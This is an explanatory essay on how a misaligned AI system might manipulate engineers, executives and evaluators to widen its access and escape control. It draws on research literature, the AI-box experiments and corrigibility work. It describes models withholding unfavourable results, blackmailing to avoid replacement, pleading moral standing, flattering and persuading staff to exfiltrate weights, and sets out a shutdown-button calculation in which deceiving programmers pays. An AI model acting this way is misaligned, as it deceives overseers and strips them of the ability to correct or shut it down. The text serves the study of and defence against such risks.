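# Manipulation of developers and overseers as a route to AI loss of control

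## Background: overseers, loss of control and the lists of severe AI risks

An AI system might escape human control by manipulating its overseers. An overseer is anyone whose decisions can widen or narrow what the system may do, such as an engineer, an executive, an outside evaluator or a government official. Many accounts of an AI escaping control involve technical feats, such as copying itself to another server or disabling the software that monitors it, but manipulation requires only that a person with authority agree to a request.

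In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new model, and its engineers already use it to write and run research code, months before any public release. The model pursues an aim that nobody gave it, and for that aim it needs machines it does not have permission to use. It tells the engineer who supervises its work that the project has stalled for lack of access. What it says about the problem is true, but it leaves out anything that might make the engineer hesitate. The engineer expands its access. No alarm sounds, because the model has not tried to break in and an authorised person made the change.

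The method in that case was plainly manipulation. Whether anyone has lost control yet is harder to say and depends on the definition used. Classifying the case as a manipulation risk, a loss-of-control risk or both matters in practice because AI companies and regulators attach their tests and duties to categories of risk, and a danger that straddles two categories can end up covered by neither.

### Who can grant what

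No one person oversees a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. The engineers who work with it decide what it can access and do from day to day. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues in 2025. The playbook distinguishes *affordances*, the resources and opportunities that a system's surroundings offer it, from *permissions*, its authorisations to use them. For example, a model with a working connection to a social media site may be able to read posts but lack permission to publish any, and that permission would be useless without the connection. The engineer in the test case may be able to grant both.

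Other people also make decisions that affect what a model can do. Whoever allocates computing power decides how many copies of a model run and for how long. Security staff decide who may read its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model elsewhere. Researchers choose the data and rewards that shape the next version, so their choices could remove an unintended aim or entrench it. Executives and safety committees approve releases, often relying on reports from safety staff and outside evaluators, so an evaluator who mistakenly judges a model safe also widens what it is allowed to do. Outside the company, the maintainers of widely used software accept or refuse code that a model has written, and officials may be able to block or allow a product. The public makes no formal decision, but executives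 find it easier to defend releasing a model that people already trust.

Some of these grants are much easier to take back than others. An engineer can revoke a permission in a minute. A company can withdraw a product, at some expense and embarrassment. Nobody can reliably recall model weights once copies have spread beyond the company.

The test case takes place in *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. This setting has drawn attention because developers now use their models for a good part of their own research. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes the danger that a misaligned system doing AI research might pass its misalignment on to more capable successors, and that the developer might then lose control of them. Stix and colleagues likewise count AI research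 among the high-stakes settings for deploying a model, along with the military and critical infrastructure.

### Misaligned systems and misuse

A *misaligned* system pursues an aim its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment does not by itself mean loss of control, because a developer might still keep the system in check with good enough safety measures, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Describing a system's aims also does not require a view about machine minds. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ascribe goals to an AI system without reference to consciousness when its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, much as people say that a corporation wants profit.

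*Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. The same conversation with the engineer would have been misuse if a fraudster had instructed the model to talk its way onto those machines. The ability to persuade can contribute to either misuse or loss of control, which is part of why it is hard to classify. Uuk and colleagues include persuasion among eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and they note that it also matters for misuse, so money spent on measuring it helps with both risks.

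### When control is lost

*Loss of control*, in its plainest sense, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's fuller wording, which lists deception among the sources of the risk. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, defines loss of control more narrowly, as a system operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

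Stix and colleagues use a 2025 incident to show how much these two definitions differ. An AI coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this incident, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The Safety Report's definition excludes it, because people regained control without much trouble.

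Stix and colleagues propose classifying outcomes by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. All 12 were above about $1.4 billion, a threshold the US government once used for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. They call anything below that threshold *deviation*, meaning harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, and do not count it as loss of control. Of the 12 scenarios above it, 8 are *bounded* loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The other 4 end in human extinction and are classed as *strict* loss of control. These figures are less reliable than they look, because Stix and colleagues had no separate data on how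 hard each scenario would be to stop. They used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of their graph show the same number.

Under this scheme, the engineer's decision in the test case is not loss of control, and it counts as a deviation only once some harm or inconvenience follows. But it may complete what Stix and colleagues call a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst can be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and they mostly describe it as coming after the vulnerability. In the test case, the model is misaligned from the start and the engineer gives it access, so if it is capable enough, it could cause loss of control without any further failure. Stix and colleagues consider a similar possibility when they advise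 anyone who grants permissions to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

Chin and colleagues think most of the literature skips the question of what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and give four requirements for it. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals; have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; have enough capacity to cope with whatever happens around them; and rely on people and systems whose goals agree well enough with their own. If any of these requirements isn't met, some control is lost.

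In one of their examples, which is close to the test case, a delivery company's driver takes the truck over the state line and steals the goods. The company has lost control of getting those parcels to its customers on time, although the driver is in control of his own goals. In the test case, the developer has likewise lost some control by the time the model uses its new access for its own ends, however slight the damage. Arguably the loss comes earlier, when the engineer agrees, because the decision rested on a misleading picture and the developer's loop had therefore already failed at the sensing stage. Chin and colleagues add that the theft can count as a failure by the company's managers, who might have set better incentives or stiffer penalties. Similarly, the test case may reveal as much about a developer's approval rules as about its model.

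Control lost in this sense can be regained. A driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely. Control can also be lost at one level and kept at another, as when a company has one truck stolen but can still deliver parcels. Chin and colleagues therefore always ask who has lost control, and at what level. The engineer's team may have lost control of one model's permissions while the company still decides whether to release the model, and can cut off the access tomorrow.

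The definition that Uuk and colleagues adopt would also apply early in the test case. It counts control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and the developer in the test case is mistaken about its model's goals. Uuk and colleagues also adopt the International AI Safety Report's distinction between *passive* loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure until oversight becomes impractical, and *active* loss of control, in which the system works against oversight. The test case has elements of both, since the engineer hands over the access willingly but does so because the model worked to get it.

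These definitions are all valid, but they suit different readers. A government planning for national emergencies has little use for a concept that covers every brief loss of control, while a developer needs one that applies before there are billions of dollars of damage. The developer can still act in the period between the two, while somebody could revoke the model's access. Whether that works depends partly on what the model has already done, since revoking a permission achieves little once the model has copied its weights elsewhere. It also depends on whether anyone has a reason to investigate. Staff want an intruder out after a break-in, but after successful manipulation the person best placed to object has already agreed, and will go on thinking the decision was sound until other evidence turns up. This seems to be the strongest reason for treating the engineer's decision as part of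 the loss-of-control problem, even under definitions on which control is not yet lost.

### Frameworks, thresholds and categories

A developer's *safety framework* is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A *risk category* is the heading under which such thresholds and safeguards are listed.

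Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and loss of control appear on most lists of severe AI risks. Manipulation appears on some.

The headings can overlap because cyber attack and manipulation are methods, while loss of control is a condition that several methods could bring about. Stix and colleagues sorted their 12 scenarios by outcome, because most scenarios in the literature involved several mechanisms that they could not separate. They placed one of the 12 under human manipulation. Under their method, a scenario in which a model persuades an engineer and later brings down a power grid would go under infrastructure, and the persuasion would not be counted. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report instead treats influence and manipulation as a form of malicious use and loss of control as a form of malfunction. In the test case, a malfunctioning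 system does the manipulating and there is no malicious user.

These groupings also change. Researchers at Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, with other risks of deception and persuasion, but later made it a separate research area.

The choice of category affects what a company tests. If persuasion counts as a danger to the public, the obvious experiment measures how far a model shifts ordinary people's opinions. If it counts as a route to loss of control, the company has reason to test whether the model could persuade company staff to approve something they shouldn't, which requires different participants and a different task. The category can also determine which deployments the rules cover. Safeguards against manipulating users naturally start at public release, but in the test case the damage may be done months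 earlier. The category also affects who must act. A team that watches customer accounts for abuse would probably never see the engineer's conversation, whereas the staff who manage internal permissions could require a colleague's approval before the change takes effect.

The test case may go unexamined even if it is classed as loss of control. Apollo Research limits its threat map to pathways in which the AI system carries out the actions without human involvement. In the test case a human makes the decisive change, so on a strict reading the map excludes that step, though it would include whatever the model does with its new access. Thresholds could also miss the case, because they usually measure one ability at a time. Stix and colleagues observe that loss of control could result from several capabilities together, and that the field has no agreed way to account for this. A model that is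 fairly persuasive and fairly good at avoiding notice might cross neither threshold and still get the engineer to make the change.

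## What counts as manipulating an overseer

The model in the test case manipulated the engineer by withholding the facts that weighed against its request, even though it said nothing false and applied no pressure. The case would be harder to judge if the model had withheld nothing, or if it had withheld something only because training had taught it that people like good news.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. *Manipulation* means influencing someone by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them rather than by giving good reasons. *Deception* means causing someone to believe something false, through false statements or selective omission. A threat attaches a penalty to refusing, and an inducement offers a reward for agreeing.

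Under these definitions, much persuasion is also manipulation, though some writers distinguish the two. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often works covertly and exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with *rational persuasion*, the use of honest and rational arguments that leave people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

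Researchers also disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one kind of manipulation, since people can manipulate without causing any false belief. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

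Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation in one of three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes these explanations and their difficulties.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, and those only if they worked as well as people imagine. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a more useful version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The usual objection is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though both are hard to miss. Widening the idea to cover all non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. "Bypassing" also describes the test case badly, because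 the engineer did deliberate, and the model relied on that deliberation after giving the engineer a one-sided account.

The test case fits better with the view of manipulation as trickery, in which a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. This might be a false belief, an unfitting emotion or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Iago does all of this to Othello. But the view has trouble explaining emotional blackmail and peer pressure, which need not trick anyone. Philosophers who favour it disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion. The second reading is hard to apply to AI systems because someone would have to establish what the model takes to be true.

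Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that a pure trick involves no pressure, and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. This kind of pressure is stronger than rational persuasion and weaker than coercion, which makes it easy to explain why blackmail and nagging are manipulative. Faden, Beauchamp and King give the example of a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor.

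The definition above, which joins trickery and pressure with an "or", covers more cases than either alone, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake. A trick produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will capture every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of the influence that caused the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. That approach seems right for a company deciding what its engineers should watch for.

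### A taxonomy built for attacks

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) defines a manipulation attack as an attempt by a misaligned system to sway employees' decisions towards outcomes that benefit the system but harm the employee or the company. It recommends that developers address manipulation explicitly in their safety cases for using a model internally, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the deployment is acceptably safe.

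Their taxonomy has three branches, each of which divides in two:

- *Incentivisation* changes what it is rational for the target to do. It is *inducement* when the system offers something, as with a bribe, and *coercion* when the system threatens something.
- *Persuasion* uses rhetoric and argument to change the target's beliefs or values. It is *rational* when it appeals to reasons that are valid, at least on the surface, and *non-rational* when it exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases.
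- *Deception* leads the target to a false belief, either *explicitly*, by false claims, or *implicitly*, by leaving out contrary evidence.

A real attempt would often combine several of these.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with coercion and rational persuasion, but the taxonomy includes both among its six types. It is also doubtful that an honest bribe is manipulation, since the engineer who takes it knows what is on offer and what it is for. The taxonomy classifies influence as manipulation according to whose interests it serves. That is sensible for a security team, which needs to know every way an employee might end up making the change. But if all influence by a misaligned system in its own interest is manipulation, nobody can ask whether such a system could be dangerous *without* manipulating anyone. The narrower definition leaves room for that question, and the six cases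 below show why it should stay open.

### Six hard cases

**A model threatens to reveal an engineer's secret** unless it gets wider access. Dassanayake and colleagues cite simulations in which a Claude model attempted blackmail to avoid replacement. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable choice but leaves their ability to reason intact. The model's threat is coercion by that definition if exposure would end the engineer's career. A threat to pass on an embarrassing remark looks more like the doctor's pressure on the patient. Both threats are manipulation in the broad sense of pressuring someone.

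If the engineer gives in, the threat can lead to loss of control. But unlike a misleading report, it also reveals that something is badly wrong with the model. If the engineer reports the threat to the security staff, the company learns of the problem and is still in control.

**A model reports only the favourable results of its research.** The taxonomy classes this as implicit deception, and the test case uses this method. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) offers a precise definition of deception. It counts a statement as deceptive on some question if the statement tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those the listener would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which someone has presented the listener with all the available relevant information and allowed enough time to think it over.

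Suppose an engineer thinks a new training method has a 50% chance of being safe, but would lower that to 30% after reading about every run. A model reports only some of the runs, and the engineer's estimate rises to 80%. The gap between what the engineer believes and what an informed engineer would believe has grown from 20 points to 50, so the report was deceptive even if every line of it was true. Tarsney counts information as available only if humanity at large can look it up. A version for overseers would have to include the company's own logs, because the missing runs are recorded there.

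How much withholding results matters for control depends on what the model was researching. If it was comparing databases, the company may buy the wrong one, but if it was testing whether its successor is safe, executives may release a system they would have held back had they seen the full results.

**A model gives a sound argument for more access.** The job needs forty machines, the model has twenty, and the attached logs confirm this. The model hasn't tricked or pressured anyone, and the engineer can check every step. Radim Belohrad, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would still object, because he holds that manipulators always misrepresent their intentions. That view has trouble explaining how a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative while being open about the reason.

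A better objection is that the model has said nothing about its unintended aim, and silence on so relevant a point looks like selective omission. But this mainly shows how little the model's argument establishes. The logs prove that the job would finish sooner with more machines, but not that this model should have them, and the engineer assumes that it will use them for the job. The objection also doesn't cover every version of the case. The model may be unable to report its own aim, since training need not give a system an accurate account of what it has learned to pursue. In that version, it says openly that nobody has verified its aims, and the engineer weighs that against a deadline and grants the access anyway. This is honest persuasion, but the company can lose control just as surely as it would after a lie if the model turns the machines to its own purposes.

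Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to lead someone to a choice that the same person, under semi-ideal conditions, would regard as worse than the one they would otherwise have made. Under this test, whether a model's sound argument to an engineer is manipulative can depend on what records the company has. If an old evaluation in a company folder shows the model's real aim, a fully informed engineer would have refused, so the argument counts as manipulative. Without that record, the same argument would not count as manipulative, even though the danger is the same.

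An engineer might approve a model's request without reading it because the model has been useful for years and has said nothing false. If the trust is simply a by-product of good work, this is hardly manipulation. Tarsney observes that people also skip deliberation when they have a very trustworthy adviser, and he takes this as a reason not to define manipulation as bypassing deliberation. People can still lose control this way, by the passive route that Uuk and colleagues describe, and a misaligned model only has to be in place when that happens.

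Dassanayake and colleagues describe a less innocent variant, in which a system earns credibility through helpful work, then cites its track record when it asks for broader access. Until that request, its logs could be identical to those of an honest system.

**A model pleads that it is a moral patient,** meaning a being whose interests count morally in their own right. Dassanayake and colleagues worry that an employee who accepted this, and concluded that the model was owed its freedom, might work against safety measures in good faith. They object only to disingenuous use of such claims and take no position on whether the claims are true. An appeal to sympathy isn't manipulative in itself. People make one when they invoke the Golden Rule and ask others to imagine how something would feel. On the trickery view, the plea is manipulative if the sympathy is misplaced, and nobody can yet say with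 confidence whether it would be.

It is easier to judge whether moral standing would justify releasing a model than whether the model has it. A person in quarantine has moral standing and is still kept there. A model that rushes an engineer into treating moral standing as enough to justify release is exploiting the engineer's decency, whether or not the model has an inner life.

A language model has already changed the mind of a person whose job was to examine it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) recounts how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was assigned in 2022 to check LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced that the model was sentient. Google had not intended the model to convince him of anything. His supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and he went public. Google remained in control throughout, partly because the decision was not Lemoine's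 alone.

**A model flatters because training rewarded approval.** This is called *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness. Carroll and colleagues explain how it can arise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to build a reward function, a formula for scoring answers, and then train the model to score well on it. This gives the model an incentive to win approval by any means that works, including a confident tone that makes wrong answers look right. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), which catalogues threats from generative AI, classifies sycophancy as manipulation whether or not anyone intends it.

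Most flattery by a model does not weaken human control over it. If a model praises an engineer's clumsy memo, the result is a memo that stays clumsy. Flattery is more serious when the engineer asks whether the plan for monitoring the model is good enough. False reassurance could then leave a gap in oversight that a misaligned system could use later, even if it had not planned to create one.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

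Nobody intended the flattering model to mislead anyone, and it may be wrong to say that the model itself intended to. On the traditional definition, a deceiver must intend to cause a belief and must think that belief is false. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) summarises Noggle's similar account of manipulation, in which a manipulator *intentionally* influences another person's attitudes.

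The best reason to require intent is that it separates manipulation from accident. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random settings could, by a very unlikely chance, produce highly skilled manipulation. More realistically, a system trying out behaviours during training might mislead someone once and never do so again. A definition that ignores intent has trouble excluding such cases. Tarsney, who rejects the requirement, grants that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not.

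However, requiring full intent seems too demanding even for humans. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them lavish presents, without consciously intending to. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

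Defining manipulation by intent is also difficult for AI systems because experts disagree about whether models have intentions at all. Tarsney argues that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of what is going on inside it, so a definition should look at effects on the listener. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also drops intent, but requires that the human's response benefit the system. This requirement is meant to capture manipulation that the system's objective systematically encourages and to exclude mere error. The definition's drawback is its breadth, and Carroll and colleagues note that a story that plays on a reader's emotions might qualify.

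Much of the dispute is about what "intent" could mean for a model. Philosophers of language often set a high standard for it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that, on the usual theories, forming an intention commits an agent to certain actions and outcomes, and an intention to communicate must also work through the audience's recognition of it. Today's chatbots may well lack such intentions. If manipulation required them, a chatbot that lacked them would not count as manipulating an engineer who granted access to a data centre because of its false report.

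Carroll and colleagues use a weaker definition of intent. They say a system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status. Ward and colleagues give a sharper test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) puts it in practical terms, saying that a system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

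A developer could try this on the test case by giving the model the extra machines before it writes to the engineer. If the omissions disappear, the model was leaving things out to get the machines. For the flattering model, the developer would guarantee approval. If the compliments stopped, that would show that the model wanted approval. Testing whether it also intended the engineer to overrate the memo would take a second trial, in which the engineer is sure to overrate it whatever the model says.

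The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a model that recognises an experiment may behave differently in it, and nobody can simply read a language model's preferences from its workings. The test can still reveal intent that no designer put there. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. Such selective behaviour is hard to attribute to chance, although it does not prove that the models planned it.

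Both sides are partly right, because a company has two decisions to make after it discovers that a model has misled an engineer. Whether the engineer's approval should stand depends on how inaccurate the engineer's understanding was, not on the model's intent. What to do about the model does depend on its intent. Better feedback in training might correct a model that misled the engineer through flattery. A model that slanted its report to obtain machines would still have a reason to mislead people after the company took the machines back, and it could try another engineer.

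## The argument that a few overseers matter more than the public

A model that fails to persuade one engineer can try another, and it may need only one of them to agree. To change a law or swing an election, it would have to persuade thousands or millions of people. That contrast supports the view that a few overseers matter more than the public in AI loss of control. The view predates today's language models and grew out of arguments about whether people could make a powerful AI safe by isolating it on a computer and communicating with it only by text.

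### The AI-box experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, expected the sealed box to fail because a sufficiently intelligent system would talk its guard into opening it. People often answered that they could keep saying no. He offered to play the AI over a private chat channel against people who were sure they would refuse, and to pay them a small sum if they still refused at the end.

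*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list message from July 2002, records two games in which the other player let Yudkowsky out of the box. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20.

Those games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky later wrote a full protocol and said he had followed the AI player's side of it all along. The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the fiction but may not offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the guard, whom he called the gatekeeper, grants it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words of release doesn't count. Gatekeepers must keep talking until the time is up, but they can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character.

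Two other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends or a committee. The AI player also decides the result of every test inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one that works, and if the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what it shows. A real overseer might well be able to consult a colleague and check a log.

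Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he took on after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. That brought his record to three releases in five games. Others have since played with mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player reports having released the AI. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims two wins, one of them as the gatekeeper.

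Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of his five games private so that readers could not tell themselves the winning argument would never have worked on them. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether he kept to the rules, and cannot tell whether he won with a general argument or one suited to a particular person. A participant in the forum discussion *AI in a box* raised both doubts early on. Hal Finney, a reader of the protocol, suggested a partial remedy in which third parties would question gatekeepers in public beforehand to show how firmly they meant to refuse.

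Five games could not show much even with transcripts, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". By his account, the players in the later games were more curious than sincerely convinced that they would refuse. They also had thousands of dollars at stake, which gave them a reason to refuse whatever they thought of the argument. A real overseer has personal incentives too, but these could favor either decision, since releasing a dangerous system could end a career and refusing a useful one could mean missing a deadline.

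The games are anecdotes, but they show that some people who felt certain that no conversation could make them open the box were wrong, even though the AI was played by a human who had two hours to persuade them by text. They don't show how often this would happen, and they leave out the arrangement that most companies would want, in which several people must agree. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant that others might try. Arenamontanus, in the forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, passed on a colleague's comparison with real prisoners. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because a system with checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal jailers is much harder to persuade than one person.

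### From gatekeepers to programmers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI system to take over the world, including hacking, strategic planning and *social manipulation*. A system could use social manipulation to persuade its gatekeepers to let it out of confinement, to recruit human supporters, or to persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action. His account therefore includes overseers, the public and governments as possible targets.

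Bostrom largely assumes that the persuasion would work. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system that skilled at manipulation could presumably win over a tired engineer, but it doesn't follow that a system merely good at manipulation could. The notes also quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

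In the book, Bostrom thinks that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for a superintelligence to finish its secret preparations for a takeover. However, those hands need not belong to an overseer. In a scenario he borrows from Yudkowsky, the system is already online and finds a gullible stranger to do some physical work for it, which he notes would take no more than human powers of persuasion. If any of several billion people could do the work, protecting the overseers hardly helps. Overseers matter earlier, while the system still needs somebody's permission to contact strangers.

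*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford, asks what a system would have to be like for its programmers not to need protection from it. A system is *corrigible* in their sense if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set four conditions. First, the system must accept attempts to alter it or switch it off. Second, it must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Third, it should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. Fourth, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new systems.

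The condition on manipulation is hard to meet because most goals give a system a reason to break it. Suppose a system chooses its actions to maximise U, a formula that scores outcomes, and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different formula, U*. If they replace U with U*, the system will stop pursuing U, and outcomes will probably score worse by U. The system therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and the easiest way may be to let the programmers believe it already follows U*. It would have this reason even without malice or a wish to survive.

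Soares and colleagues work the point out in a small model with a shutdown button. The system acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It earns points for its task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. An honest system can expect 60 points. Now suppose the system can mislead the programmers, which lowers the task's value to 95 points but cuts the chance of a press to 20%. It can then expect 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80 points, so it does better by misleading them. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true whenever shutting down is worth less than about 87 points.

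A very high reward for shutting down gives the system a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers. In this simple model, a shutdown reward equal to the most the task could yield removes the incentives both to cause shutdown and to prevent it. But Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

Soares and colleagues also reject the obvious fix of penalizing deception and manipulation. A system with a reason to mislead people would still have that reason, and would search for ways to change their beliefs that the programmers' definition didn't cover. There would be many, since philosophers can't agree on whether a true but one-sided report is deceptive. The researchers would rather have a system that never runs this search, even if the programmers expect it to fail.

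Later writers extended the condition beyond programmers. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following the instructions of a human overseer "without inappropriately influencing them". According to the reference site Arbital, how to specify preferences that avoid the incentive to manipulate is an open problem. This work concerns idealised agents that maximise a score. Experiments are needed to establish whether it applies to language models, which developers train rather than write.

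### The argument applied to AI companies

Dassanayake and colleagues shifted the focus from a guard at a terminal to a company whose staff use the model every day. They argue that misaligned systems are likely to attempt manipulation, that these attempts are likely to succeed unless companies add countermeasures, and that success could be catastrophic. Their taxonomy of manipulation attacks includes bribery and honest argument.

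Proponents of this argument expect AI systems to try to manipulate developers and overseers, partly because a misaligned system would have reason to escape its restrictions whatever its goal, and partly because the opportunity is obvious. Security researchers have long regarded people as the weakest link in a computer system. A model in internal deployment talks to staff in many roles and at every level, and it could try many different approaches. Proponents also cite simulations in which models have deceived or threatened people.

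Dassanayake and colleagues base their case that manipulation could succeed on features of AI companies as well as on tests of how persuasive models are. Competition makes staff receptive to arguments for moving fast. The work is so technical that few people can check what a model says about it. A model doesn't get tired, and can keep up a campaign over months or across many employees at once. Existing methods of controlling untrusted models mostly check for sabotage in the code they write, but an attempt to steer a decision can look just like helpful advice. Even so, the researchers thought in 2025 that the systems of the day were unlikely to be capable of advanced attacks. Their forecast was for the next few years, and for companies without defences aimed at manipulation.

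Dassanayake and colleagues see two routes to catastrophe. In one, a manipulated employee helps the model copy its weights to a server outside the company, where it can run without oversight and gather resources. In the other, the model slowly changes the company's culture until rigorous testing seems overcautious and staff come to see regulators as opponents. The second route is hard to reconcile with the idea that one person's agreement is enough, because it requires changing opinion across a company, which could be as slow as changing it across a country. They think the cultural change would be harder to undo than a technical fault, though, since patching software is easier than changing the values of the people in charge of safety.

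They also argue that even a modest probability of an outcome this bad deserves serious attention. That is fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying that all three steps are likely.

### Four premises

Taken together, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. Few people hold the authority to widen what an AI system may do.
2. A misaligned system would have reason to influence those people.
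3. It could succeed with enough of them, and sometimes one would be enough.
4. One success can bring lasting gains, whereas mass influence is slow, noisy and often reversible.

If all four claims are true, a misaligned system trying to escape control would do better to manipulate its overseers than the public, and protecting the overseers should take priority.

The first premise is true of any single decision. A handful of people can change a given permission, and perhaps fewer can move the model's weights. Across a whole company, though, hundreds of people may each be able to grant some kind of permission. That helps an AI system looking for one person it can manipulate, so the argument depends on the people with authority being fewer than the public but more numerous than a single guard.

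*Corrigibility* gives a theoretical reason to accept the second premise, and the AI-box games offer a little support for the third. Both premises also depend on experiments with real models and real people.

The fourth premise has the least support in the primary texts. Bostrom says that a takeover through politics might be unnecessarily slow, but he is comparing it with what a superintelligence could do by building its own machines at molecular speed. That comparison is irrelevant to whether a model inside a company would do better by manipulating an engineer or an electorate. Successfully manipulating an overseer also doesn't always bring lasting gains. In the test case, a manager who sees a reason to can take back the extra machines, unless the model has already done something irreversible with them.

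### What a second signature is worth

The third premise depends heavily on a company's approval rules, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 employees can each widen a model's access on their own, and each has a 1% chance per year of yielding to the model. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 hold out for a year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one yields is about 87%. Training that cut each person's chance to 0.1% would lower the 87% to about 18%. Letting only 20 people grant access, with each person's chance still at 1%, would have almost the same effect.

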